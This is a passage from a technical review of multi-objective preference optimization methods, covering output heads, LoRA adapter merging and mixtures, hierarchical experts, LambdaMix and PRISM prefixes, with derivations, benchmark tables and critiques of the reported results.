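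*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) describes another effect, in DPO on data where each response also has a separate score, such as one for safety or correctness. Pairs whose preferred response has the worse score tend to push the model the wrong way on that score, and the remaining pairs tend to correct this. In the conflict test, every pair that helps one objective tends to hurt the other, whereas many pairs in the full dataset should help both. This helps explain why single-head DPO did so much worse on the conflict test than on the full dataset. It doesn't explain why both scores ended below their starting points, since each half of the data should also improve its own objective.

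The size of the collapse is also surprising because the training may have been so short. If Shen and colleagues used the same settings as in the main experiment, one pass over 7,500 pairs would take 63 steps, compared with about 1,400 for the full data. Those 1,400 steps raised the single-head model's helpfulness by 0.05, while the 63 steps would have lowered it by 0.21. They may have trained for longer or with different settings, or something else may have gone wrong in this run. The small standard deviations do not rule out such a problem if the three runs only repeat the sampling of answers from one trained model.

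Recording the probabilities of both responses during training would show whether displacement occurred. Retraining with several random seeds would show whether the collapse is typical.

The conflict test also produced the clearest specialization on human values. The gaps between the helpfulness and honesty heads are about two to three times as large as on the full dataset, and each gap is about three standard errors. Heads seem to diverge more when their labels disagree more often.

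### Five objectives in one model

Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five heads, two for mathematics and three for human values:

| Model | Math: accuracy | Math: engagement | Helpful | Honest | Truthful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.647 | 0.446 | 0.328 |
| MAH-DPO, five heads | 0.725 | 0.859 | 0.653 | 0.452 | 0.348 |

All five scores improved, and the researchers conclude that there was no negative transfer, meaning that training on the other objectives did not lower any objective's score. But a score can rise above the base model's and still be lower than it would have been with fewer objectives, so the scores should be compared with those of models each trained on a single domain.

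For mathematics, that comparison exists and supports their conclusion. The two-head mixture started from the same model as the five-head model and had the same accuracy. Its engagement score was 0.873 and the five-head model's was 0.859, a difference of less than one standard deviation.

The three-head model started from Llama 3.1 8B and the five-head model from Qwen, so their human-values scores are not directly comparable. But the five-head model gained much less, 0.006 for helpfulness and honesty and 0.020 for truthfulness, compared with about 0.06 on each for the three-head mixture. Qwen may have gained less because it started with higher scores and had less to learn, or because the mathematics data interfered. Training Qwen on the human-values pairs alone would distinguish these explanations.

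Shen and colleagues leave experiments with ten or more objectives to future work, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites the preprint, but no independent replication or reuse of MAH-DPO seems to have appeared since the conference.

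## Giving each objective its own adapter

The heads of a MAH-DPO model all receive the same hidden state and differ only in how they turn it into scores. Adapters sit inside the layers, so they change the hidden state itself. Suppose a developer freezes the backbone $\theta_0$ and the output head $W$, and gives each objective $i$ its own set of LoRA matrices, $\phi_i$. The two designs then compute

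$$\text{heads: } z_i = W_i^\top h(\theta_b) \qquad\qquad \text{adapters: } z_i = W^\top h(\theta_0, \phi_i)$$

Giving each objective its own adapter removes the main limit on what a head can do. In the earlier yes-or-no example, no head could answer correctly from $a$ and $b$ unless an earlier layer had computed their product. An adapter can change the earlier layers so that they compute it.

With a frozen backbone, the objectives also share no gradient, because $\phi_j$ contains the only trainable parameters that affect the loss for objective $j$. Training all the adapters together therefore gives the same result as training each one in a separate run, so the objectives can neither interfere with nor help each other.

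DPO needs less memory in this design because the developer can switch the adapter off to restore the starting model and use that as the reference. MAH-DPO keeps a second full network in memory for this purpose.

Changing the mixing weights partway through an answer is harder with adapters than with heads. The intermediate results that a model stores for the earlier text depend on the adapters, so the program has to process that text again or continue with results from the old mixture.

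### Training the adapters separately and merging them

The soup was the earliest way to combine such adapters. In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues started from one instruction-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter, rather than a full model, for each reward. To serve a user, a developer tries several sets of mixing weights on validation examples, keeps the set that scores best by that user's standard, and merges the adapters with those weights. Running the merged model takes no more compute or memory than running a single model.

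Most of these experiments used two rewards, but Rame and colleagues also averaged four adapters for a general assistant. In image captioning, averaging five models, each trained on a different quality measure, gave the best balance across all five.

Jang and colleagues also tested new preferences that users write after the first models are trained. Soups remained competitive with a single model that is given the preferences in its prompt.

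### Why merging differs from mixing outputs

For linear heads, averaging the matrices gives exactly the same result as mixing the logits. The same is true of adapters within a single layer, as long as they receive the same input $x$:

$$W_0x + \sum_i w_i B_iA_i x = \Big(W_0 + \sum_i w_i B_iA_i\Big)x$$

The program can therefore add up the adapters' outputs in each layer or merge the adapters into the weights beforehand. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds up the outputs because its mixing weights change with every input, and merging would mean recomputing the weight matrices each time. For a square layer of width $d$, merging an adapter of rank $r$ takes $rd^2$ multiplications, and applying it unmerged takes $2rd$ per token. The two methods need the same number of multiplications after $d/2$ tokens, or 1,792 tokens for a layer 3,584 wide. Leaving the adapters unmerged also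 lets a service give each user in a batch different mixing weights, as it can with heads.

The equivalence fails for the network as a whole, because each adapter changes the input to the next layer. Take a network of two layers that each multiply their input by 1. One adapter adds 1 to both weights, so an input of 1 produces $2 \times 2 = 4$. Another subtracts 1 from both, which produces 0. Mixing the two outputs equally gives 2, but averaging the adapters restores the original weights and gives 1. If the adapters add $a_1$ and $a_2$ instead, the gap between mixing and merging is

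$$w_1(1+a_1)^2 + w_2(1+a_2)^2 - (1+w_1a_1+w_2a_2)^2 = w_1w_2(a_1-a_2)^2$$

The gap grows with the square of the difference between the adapters. This helps explain why soups work when the models stay close to their common starting point.

Averaging the factors $A$ and $B$ separately causes another error, even within one layer:

$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac14(B_1A_1+B_2A_2) + \tfrac14(B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

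The correct average of two adapters is $\tfrac12(B_1A_1+B_2A_2)$. Averaging the $B$ and $A$ matrices separately and then multiplying them gives $\tfrac14(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$ instead. The last two products pair one objective's $B$ with the other's $A$, a combination that neither training run produced. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives the general formula, in which the weight on each adapter's own product is squared. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the second adapter's product therefore has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

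The result of averaging the factors separately also depends on an arbitrary choice of signs. Reversing the signs of both factors leaves an adapter unchanged, since $(-B)(-A) = BA$, but averaging the original factors with the reversed ones gives zero. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately reduced performance by more than 10% on average, compared with multiplying them first.

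### Adding an adapter that all objectives share

Separate adapters have no way to use what the objectives have in common. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one more adapter, $\phi_{\text{sh}}$, that every objective trains. For a batch from objective $j$, the program activates that objective's adapter and the shared one and minimizes

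$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta_0 + \phi_j + \phi_{\text{sh}})$$

Only objective $j$ contributes gradients to its own adapter $\phi_j$, while all objectives contribute gradients to the shared adapter $\phi_{\text{sh}}$. The shared adapter has the same role as the backbone in MAH-DPO, and conflicting gradients can still cancel in it. But each objective can correct an unwanted shared change in any layer that has an adapter, whereas a MAH-DPO head can correct it only at the output.

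The six objectives in this work are training tasks for robot control, not human preferences. The language model learns to predict a robot's next state, fill in a missing part of a movement, continue a movement forward, reconstruct one backward, describe one in words and produce one from a description. The generated movements then become extra training data for a control policy.

Removing the shared adapter lowered the average success rate on 30 simulated robot-arm tasks from 69.8% to 63.1%. But the control policy's adapter starts as a copy of the shared one, so this also removed its starting point. The main ablations also lack a version in which all six objectives train only one adapter. The ablations support sharing, but do not show whether the separate adapters reduced interference.

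### A hierarchy of experts

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) keeps the adapters separate but replaces simple averaging with a trained combination. Its method, hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE), has two kinds of experts and a rule that chooses among them. Each expert corresponds to one set of preference weights, such as (1, 0) for helpfulness alone or (0.5, 0.5) for an equal balance.

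The first kind is a LoRA expert, an adapter that Li and colleagues extract from an existing model. They subtract the starting model's weights from those of a model trained for one objective and set the smallest 40% of the differences to zero. They then break each matrix of differences into simple components, keep the largest 128 and rescale the result. The model trained for mathematics solved 70.6% of a set of school problems, and the adapter extracted from it solved 66.3%. Li and colleagues chose the scaling factor using test results, so the adapter's score may be slightly too high.

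They also merge the specialists for intermediate preferences, using methods that strengthen changes the specialists agree on and suppress those that conflict, and then extract an adapter from the result. When they merged models for Chinese, mathematics and programming, these methods scored 54% to 56% on the mathematics problems, compared with 48.7% for a simple weighted sum. The compressed adapter scored 50.4%, losing most of that gain.

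The second kind, a router expert, has a small linear router in each layer that computes one score per adapter from the layer's input. The scores determine how much each adapter contributes, so the mixture can differ between layers and between tokens. Reinforcement learning trains only the routers, which have about 8 million parameters for three objectives.

Router training multiplies each objective's shortfall from its target by the user's weight, then focuses on the objective with the largest result. This method, called Tchebycheff scalarization, can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. One of the first two has the highest weighted sum whatever the weights. With a target of 1 on each objective and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each of the first two policies and 0.3 for the third,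 so Tchebycheff scalarization selects the third.

For N objectives, HoE finds the N experts whose weights are closest to the user's preference weights, then expresses the user's weights as a mixture of theirs. For example, with experts at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), a user who asks for (0.7, 0.3) is closest to the first two. Mixing 40% of the first with 60% of the second gives (0.7, 0.3).

Mixing the experts nearest to a user's weights cannot always reproduce those weights. One published three-objective setup has an expert for each single objective, one for equal weights and one for (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). For a user who wants (0.5, 0.5, 0), the three nearest are the equal-weif expert, the (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) expert and one of the single-objective experts, but no mixture of them gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Li and colleagues also describe dividing the space of preferences into regions with experts at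 the corners, and the program would have to choose experts that way to avoid this problem.

### What HoE achieved

Li and colleagues tested HoE on seven text-generation tasks, including assistance, summarization and mathematics. The tests covered 14 objectives and 200 sets of preference weights, and compared HoE with 15 baselines. Most results come from Llama 2 7B. With two objectives, HoE had a better Pareto front than soups and Shi and colleagues' logit mixing in every comparison. It also beat Rewards-in-Context, which writes the desired reward scores into the prompt, in five of seven cases.

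The five-objective test used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table compares equal weights with a setting that gives complexity and verbosity a third each:

| Method | Average, equal weights | Complexity | Verbosity | Average, shifted weights | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Soup | 58.2 | 37.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 | 40.5 | 44.3 |
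| Logit mixing | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 60.5 | 42.9 | 48.1 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 61.1 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 59.6 | 44.0 | 49.9 |
| HoE | 62.1 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 62.1 | 43.2 | 49.3 |

HoE has the highest average in both settings, though the averages count all five objectives equally even when the user weights them unequally. When the scores are weighted by the shifted preferences, HoE still leads Rewards-in-Context, by 55.1 to 54.0. But it responds least to the change in weights, with complexity rising by only 0.4 points and verbosity by 1.8. Besides the five specialists, this setup had one merged adapter and one router expert trained for equal weights, which may be too few to follow the user's preferences closely.

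With three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor), HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 comparisons on two datasets that none of the models had trained on. Li and colleagues write that PAD, which guides generation with a second model, slightly outperformed it in the other three, but one of those gaps is large. On HelpSteer2, when the user wanted both helpfulness and harmlessness, HoE scored 0.66, PAD 0.95, a soup 0.74 and the untrained model 0.63. HoE did very well on each of these objectives alone (2.36 and 1.50), so its difficulty was in combining them.

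The reward models used to train the routers also scored the results, which favors HoE over baselines that did not train on those models. Li and colleagues report similar conclusions from GPT-4's judgments.

They also say that HoE needs no model training and the least storage. The first claim holds only if someone has already trained a specialist for every objective, a dependence they list as a limitation. The second is inconsistent with their cost table, which lists 7.64 billion stored parameters for HoE and 7.48 billion for soups. HoE took 1.23 times as long as a merged model to generate text, while logit mixing, which runs every specialist, took 3.1 times as long.

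### Training the adapters for the mixtures users will request

More recently, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) describes LambdaMix, a method that trains the adapters as a mixture from the start. At each training step, LambdaMix picks preference weights $\lambda$, mixes the adapters with them and generates eight responses per prompt. It scores the responses on every objective, combines the scores with the same $\lambda$ and reinforces the responses that did better than the rest of their group.

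In this design, each objective's gradient reaches both adapters. If $G$ is the gradient for a layer's merged weight matrix, the gradient for the product $B_iA_i$ is proportional to $\lambda_i G$, so each step pushes both adapters in the same direction, one harder than the other. They specialize because a step that gives the helpfulness reward more weight also gives the helpfulness adapter the larger share of the update.

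Karouzos and Aletras tested this by varying only the adapter mixture, only the reward weights, or neither. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Hypervolume is the area covered by the score pairs that at least one setting of the model matches or beats on both objectives, so higher is better. The ranges show how far users can move each score by changing the weights.

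| Varied during training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The gradient formula explains the narrow ranges. If the reward weights stay fixed, both adapters train toward the same goal. If the mixture stays at one half each, both receive the same gradient whatever the goal. An adapter therefore needs more than its own parameters to specialize. MAH-DPO heads avoid this problem because each trains only on its own objective.

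Karouzos and Aletras also compared LambdaMix with a simple weighted merge of two separately trained adapters and with their own version of HoE. The table shows hypervolume on two tasks. The second task requires solving mathematics problems correctly while following instructions about format, length or wording.

| Model | Safety: merge | Safety: HoE | Safety: LambdaMix | Math: merge | Math: HoE | Math: LambdaMix |
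|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.624 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.414 | 0.558 | 0.529 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.791 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.874 | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.748 | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.890 |

LambdaMix did best on all three Qwen models, and HoE did best on Olmo. HoE's routers and extra adapter improved on simple merging in seven of the eight comparisons, but the gain on the Qwen models was at most 0.03. This version of HoE used adapters of rank 8, whereas Li and colleagues found that HoE needed rank 128 for mathematics, so the original might do better.

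LambdaMix also needed the least training, with 32,000 generated responses compared with 64,000 for merging and 96,000 for HoE, counting the specialists. But on a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording, the standard version of LambdaMix did worse than both HoE and merging on Qwen3.5-9B. A version that did not rescale each objective's scores before combining them did better than both. All the tests had just two objectives.

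### Several B matrices with one A matrix

Adapters can also share some of their own parameters. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *HydraLoRA*, trained separate adapters on different types of task and compared the matrices. The $A$ matrices were very similar and the $B$ matrices clearly different. They concluded that $A$ captures what the tasks have in common and $B$ what is specific to each. HydraLoRA therefore uses one $A$ and several $B$ matrices:

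$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \omega_i B_i A$$

A router sets the weights $\omega_i$ from the input. During training, it also divides the examples among the $B$ matrices, so the examples don't need task labels.

The similarity of the $A$ matrices is weaker evidence than it seems. Adapters that start from the same random $A$ may end up with similar $A$ matrices simply because training changed them little. $B$ starts at zero, so everything in it comes from training. Tian and colleagues themselves attribute the pattern to how the matrices are initialized.

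Each layer of this design resembles a small MAH-DPO model. The shared matrix $A$ compresses the layer's input into a few numbers, and each $B$ matrix transforms those numbers differently. Sharing $A$ removes the cross terms, because averaging the $B$ matrices gives the exact average of the adapters. If the averaging weights were fixed, a developer could merge the $B$ matrices into one, but HydraLoRA's weights depend on the input, so its $B$ matrices must stay separate.

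Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general instructions with HydraLoRA answered 47.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores were only slightly lower with an ordinary adapter that had twice as many parameters (46.6%) and with four small adapters that together had as many parameters as the ordinary one (46.9%).

### A single adapter with aligned tasks

Liu, Chang and Wu (2025), in *From Isolation to Alignment*, question whether such structures are necessary. They removed the router from a HydraLoRA-like design and summed the outputs of all the $B$ matrices. This version, M-LoRA, averaged 75.5% on five tasks, compared with 74.0% for HydraLoRA, even though its $B$ matrices were nearly identical.

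Removing HydraLoRA's router lowered its score by 0.5 points, so the router does not explain HydraLoRA's weaker performance. Liu and colleagues attribute most of M-LoRA's advantage to dropout, which randomly hides part of the input from each $B$ matrix during training. After training, the $B$ matrices add up to a single matrix, so M-LoRA is equivalent to one ordinary adapter and has no extra capacity when it generates text. Its advantage must therefore come from how it is trained.

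They then raised the rank of an ordinary adapter to give it about as many parameters as the more complex designs. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama 2 7B scored 42.2% with this adapter and 41.5% with HydraLoRA. The original HydraLoRA comparison on this test used a much smaller ordinary adapter, which scored about five points lower.

Their own method, Align-LoRA, keeps the single adapter and adds a term to the loss. For each task, it calculates the mean and variance of the numbers that $A$ produces, and it penalizes differences between tasks. The main version measures those differences with KL divergence. A second version uses another measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The table shows scores on BIG-Bench Hard after training on five other tasks:

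| Model | Ordinary LoRA | HydraLoRA | M-LoRA | Align-LoRA, KL | Align-LoRA, MMD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 52.2 |

The KL version scored highest on every model while using the fewest trainable parameters. It also led on eight tasks it had trained on, averaging 84.0% with Qwen2.5-7B compared with 80.9% for HydraLoRA. The MMD version did worse than ordinary LoRA on both Qwen models, although Liu and colleagues argue that aligning the tasks works whichever measure one uses.

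These experiments cover general tasks such as answering questions and solving mathematics problems, and the conclusion may not apply to alignment objectives. Question-answering and mathematics prompts look different, so one adapter can produce the right behavior for each based on the input alone. But helpfulness and honesty can call for different answers to the same prompt, and the prompt does not indicate which one the user prefers.

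The additional loss might also change little. Shen and colleagues' helpfulness and honesty pairs come from the same dataset, so $A$'s outputs probably already have similar means and variances for both objectives. The conflict is in the labels, which this loss does not use.

The results suggest that a single adapter with the same total number of parameters would be a useful control in multi-objective experiments. Karouzos and Aletras come close to this control with a baseline that states the preferences in the prompt and trains one adapter, but it has half as many parameters as LambdaMix. On Qwen3.5-9B, the baseline's hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.776, higher than merging or HoE but well below LambdaMix. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested MAH-DPO, so there is still no direct comparison between adapters and output heads trained on the same preference data.

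## Giving each objective its own learned prefix in reinforcement learning

A learned prefix is the smallest of the separate parts. It usually comes before the user's text and leaves the backbone fixed, as in *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026). PRISM, which Liang and colleagues released in July 2026, instead places the prefix between the question and the response and trains the backbone along with it. It uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, so the model writes its own responses and reward functions score them.

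### One prefix per reward and one for failures

With $N$ rewards, PRISM has $N+1$ prefixes, and running the shared model with one of them gives a branch. Each of the $N$ positive branches learns to score well on one reward. The remaining branch, the negative one, learns to produce bad responses, so that the program can subtract its logits from the others:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i z_i - \gamma z_{\text{neg}}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i - \gamma = 1$$

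This is the geometric-mean mixture used for heads, with one negative weight. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the value used in one experiment, raising a token's logit by 2 in the negative branch lowers its mixed logit by only 0.1.

PRISM builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores them. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

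One training step works as follows:

1. The mixed policy generates four responses to a prompt.
2. Each reward function scores all four, and the program computes a separate set of advantages for each reward.
3. Each positive branch trains on the advantages for its own reward, which changes its prefix and the backbone.
4. The negative branch trains on a failure score that combines all the rewards. This changes only the negative prefix, so the backbone never learns to produce failures.

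In the experiments, the trainable part of the backbone was a rank-32 LoRA adapter. Every prefix starts as the embedding of a line break, so all branches are identical at first.

Liang and colleagues want the failure score to be high whenever a response does badly on any one reward. If $a_i$ is the advantage for reward $i$, positive branch $i$ trains on $\sigma(a_i) - c$ and the negative branch on

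$$c - \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Taking $c = 0.5$, a response with an advantage of $-1$ on both of two rewards gets a failure score of 0.23. If it has $-1$ on one and $+1$ on the other, the score is only 0.06. With three rewards, one $-1$ and two $+1$ give $-0.02$, so the negative branch learns to avoid that response instead of imitating it. Good scores on other rewards can therefore hide a failure.

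### The three baselines

The simplest baseline adds the rewards and runs GRPO on the total. The second multiplies the rewards, so when each is 0 or 1, a response earns credit only if it satisfies every objective. The third is group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026).

GDPO addresses the loss of information that occurs when GRPO sums rewards before normalizing them. Suppose the program samples two responses and scores each with two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of $-0.71$ and $0.71$. If the second earns both, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is twice as large. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and adds the results, which gives $-1.41$ and $1.41$ in the second case. It then rescales the sums across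 the whole batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger.

Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, does not help when two rewards directly oppose each other. Suppose two of three responses are correct but badly formatted, and the third is well formatted but wrong. The correctness advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and $-1.15$, and the format advantages are the same numbers with opposite signs. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives nonzero advantages in this case, but with equal weights their formula gives zero for all three. PRISM keeps the two sets of advantages separate and trains a different prefix on each. But the two updates to the backbone still cancel as long as the branches are identical, as they do for MAH-DPO heads.

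The version of GDPO that Liang and colleagues describe rescales the sums within each group instead of across the batch. In the two-response example, this turns $-1.41$ and $1.41$ back into $-0.71$ and $0.71$, which removes the distinction GDPO was meant to preserve. If their code follows their formula, their GDPO baseline was weaker than the original method. That may not matter much, since GDPO's improvement over summed rewards varies. Over five runs, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.9% tool-calling accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with summed rewards. But in the programming tests in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), GDPO was within 0.2 points of summed rewards at three of four model sizes.

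### What the extra branches cost

A prefix takes almost no storage. Eight vectors for Qwen2.5-7B contain 28,672 numbers, about 19,000 times fewer than an output head. But prefixes require more computation than heads when the model generates text. Each prefix changes the hidden states after it, so every branch needs its own pass through the backbone for every token. Three rewards require four passes, whereas any number of heads can share one. Developers also cannot merge prefixes exactly, as they can with heads, because the layers between the prefix and the logits are nonlinear.

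PRISM runs its branches in parallel as a batch, so extra branches barely slow its responses. On Qwen2.5-3B, Liang and colleagues measured 2.01 seconds per response for a single policy, 2.04 with two rewards and 2.12 with three. Peak memory stayed at 63.74 GB, probably because the serving software reserves a fixed amount in advance. The researchers acknowledge that computation and memory still grow in proportion to the number of branches.

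Multiplying the measured times by the measured speeds gives about 256 tokens in each case, which suggests that the test generated one response at a time. This usually leaves a GPU with spare capacity. On a busy server, the extra branches would compete with other users' requests, and a model with three rewards might serve only about a quarter as many people.

Placing the prefix after the question reduces this computation somewhat. The question's hidden states do not depend on the text that follows, so a program can compute them once for all the branches.

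### Science questions

Liang and colleagues trained three small models on multiple-choice science questions and tested them on ScienceQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. One reward was for choosing the right answer and the other for putting the reasoning and the answer in marked sections. The table gives percentages, with the best of the three baselines chosen separately for each score:

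| Model and test | Format: best baseline | Format: PRISM | Correct: best baseline | Correct: PRISM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, ScienceQA | 80.4 | 95.3 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA | 27.7 | 81.3 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ScienceQA | 100.0 | 99.5 | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPQA | 77.5 | 88.0 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ScienceQA | 99.8 | 99.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
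| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA | 88.0 | 88.2 | 29.9 | 31.9 |

PRISM's large gains are in format. Its biggest overall lead, 17.8 points over GDPO on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, is an average over six scores (format, correctness and the two together, on each of two tests). Correctness contributes only 1.1 of those points. This model never produced the required format before training, so it had a lot to gain from learning it.

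PRISM was also the most accurate in all six rows, but by small margins. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and none of the trained models exceeded 33%. The test has 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points. PRISM's leads on GPQA range from 0.2 to 2.2 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, every method lowered GPQA accuracy from the original 33.9%, and PRISM lowered it least.

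The published GPQA average for Qwen2.5-1.5B with PRISM appears to be wrong. The table gives 58.45, but the three scores (87.95, 29.24 and 25.67) average 47.6. All the other averages match their scores. Correcting the error lowers PRISM's overall score for this model from 71.3 to 65.9 and its lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to 2.6.

### Tool use, helpfulness and safety

The tool-use test, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Liang and colleagues measured correctness in two ways. Exact match requires the model's marked-up tool calls to earn the full correctness reward. The benchmark's own checker ignores mistakes in the markup. The results for Qwen2.5-3B are percentages:

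| Method | Format | Exact match | Benchmark's checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 16.0 | 7.2 | 49.3 |
| Summed rewards | 64.4 | 27.8 | 51.3 |
| Multiplied rewards | 88.2 | 33.7 | 51.0 |
| GDPO | 93.8 | 36.4 | 52.1 |
| PRISM | 95.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |

Training greatly changed the model's formatting but had much less effect on its ability to choose the right call. PRISM led GDPO by 1.4 points on format and 1.3 on the benchmark's checker, and trailed by 0.2 on exact match. On the checker, PRISM was ahead in only one of the three groups of tasks, where it scored 80.4% to GDPO's 76.1%, and GDPO was slightly ahead in the other two.

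Another test began with a reward for correctness, then added one for format and one for reasoning length. As rewards were added, PRISM's accuracy hardly changed, while GDPO and multiplied rewards lost accuracy. Summed rewards kept their accuracy but did much worse on format and length. These results are consistent with separate branches reducing interference.

PRISM also learned faster, approaching its final scores after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. Since every run stopped at 6,000 steps, some of its advantage may come from speed. But each PRISM step takes more computation because four branches process every response. Under the update rule, each positive branch also changes the backbone separately, so the backbone may receive three updates where a baseline makes one. Comparing the methods at equal computation would separate these effects.

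For helpfulness and safety, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from the Alpaca dataset. PRISM scored 3.17 on helpfulness and 3.65 on harmlessness, while the highest baseline scores were 3.03 and 3.49. It also beat the baselines on both measures in two other datasets, by 0.02 to 0.12. The scores come from reward models and have no natural unit, and the training rewards came from the same project's models. The results don't include scores for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether a lead of 0.14 is large compared with the effect of training.

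Liang and colleagues give one score for each method in these comparisons, with no repeated training runs or measure of uncertainty. The small signed numbers beside the science scores are changes from the base model, not error margins. Large differences, such as those in format on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of one or two points could be.

### Removing one part at a time

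The strongest evidence about separate prefixes comes from retraining PRISM on tool use with one part changed:

| Version | Format | Exact match | Benchmark's checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full PRISM | 95.23 | 36.20 | 53.46 |
| One positive policy shared by all rewards | 94.03 | 34.38 | 52.56 |
| No negative branch | 94.86 | 34.75 | 52.84 |
| Responses sampled from individual branches | 94.84 | 34.59 | 52.48 |
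| Failure score from the highest advantage | 95.02 | 33.70 | 52.43 |
| Failure score from a log-average | 95.06 | 34.58 | 52.62 |
| Failure score from the mean advantage | 93.27 | 33.90 | 53.12 |

Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered exact match from 36.20% to 34.38%. This supports separation, but the difference is under two points, and the other changes lowered exact match by about as much. The MAH-DPO experiments lack a similar control.

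All six altered versions of PRISM score between 33.7% and 34.8% on exact match, below GDPO's 36.4%. Every part of PRISM may be necessary, but the full version may also have scored well by chance. Exact match was lower with any of the three alternative formulas for the failure score than with no negative branch. If the researchers chose their formula because it did best on this test, that choice accounts for part of the negative branch's measured benefit.

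### Changing the balance after training

One reason to mix policies is that reward weights are an unreliable control. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve math problems correctly and keep its answers short. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model learned to keep answers short, the easier objective, almost regardless of its weight. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better and needs no extra branches. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on those problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

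Liang and colleagues tested PRISM's mixing weights on one group of tool-use tasks. They gave one positive branch at a time a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each, with $\gamma = 0.05$. Each score was highest when its own branch had the 0.55 weight, reaching 31.53% for exact match, 98.08% for correct format and 108.0 for average reasoning length.

In one example, a user asks to buy two cinema tickets. The model calls the purchasing function with the right details when correctness has more weight, but looks up show times instead when format or length does. The length setting also produces the longest reasoning. The weights therefore change the output in the expected direction, but all three settings are fairly balanced, so the example gives little evidence of how far a user can move the trade-off.

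The test also covers only tool use, where the learning rate was $10^{-5}$. The helpfulness and safety run used $10^{-6}$ and 540 steps. If the optimizer was Adam, each number in a prefix could move by at most about 0.0005, while the numbers in a token embedding are typically around 0.02. All the prefixes start equal, so they would probably stay very similar, and changing the weights would make little difference.

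### Writing the weights in the prompt

The desired balance can also go into the prompt as ordinary text, which requires no separate parameters and only one pass through the model. Gupta and colleagues used this approach in MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO). At each training step, the program draws random weights and writes them before the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model generates two responses, reward models score both on each objective, and the program uses the same weights to combine each response's scores. The response with the higher total becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update.

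Writing the weights in the prompt also resolves contradictory labels. A cautious answer can be preferred when harmlessness has most of the weight and rejected when helpfulness does, and the two labels don't conflict because they belong to different prompts. But the model has to learn what the numbers mean, whereas PRISM's weights act directly on the logits. Gupta and colleagues note that the written weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

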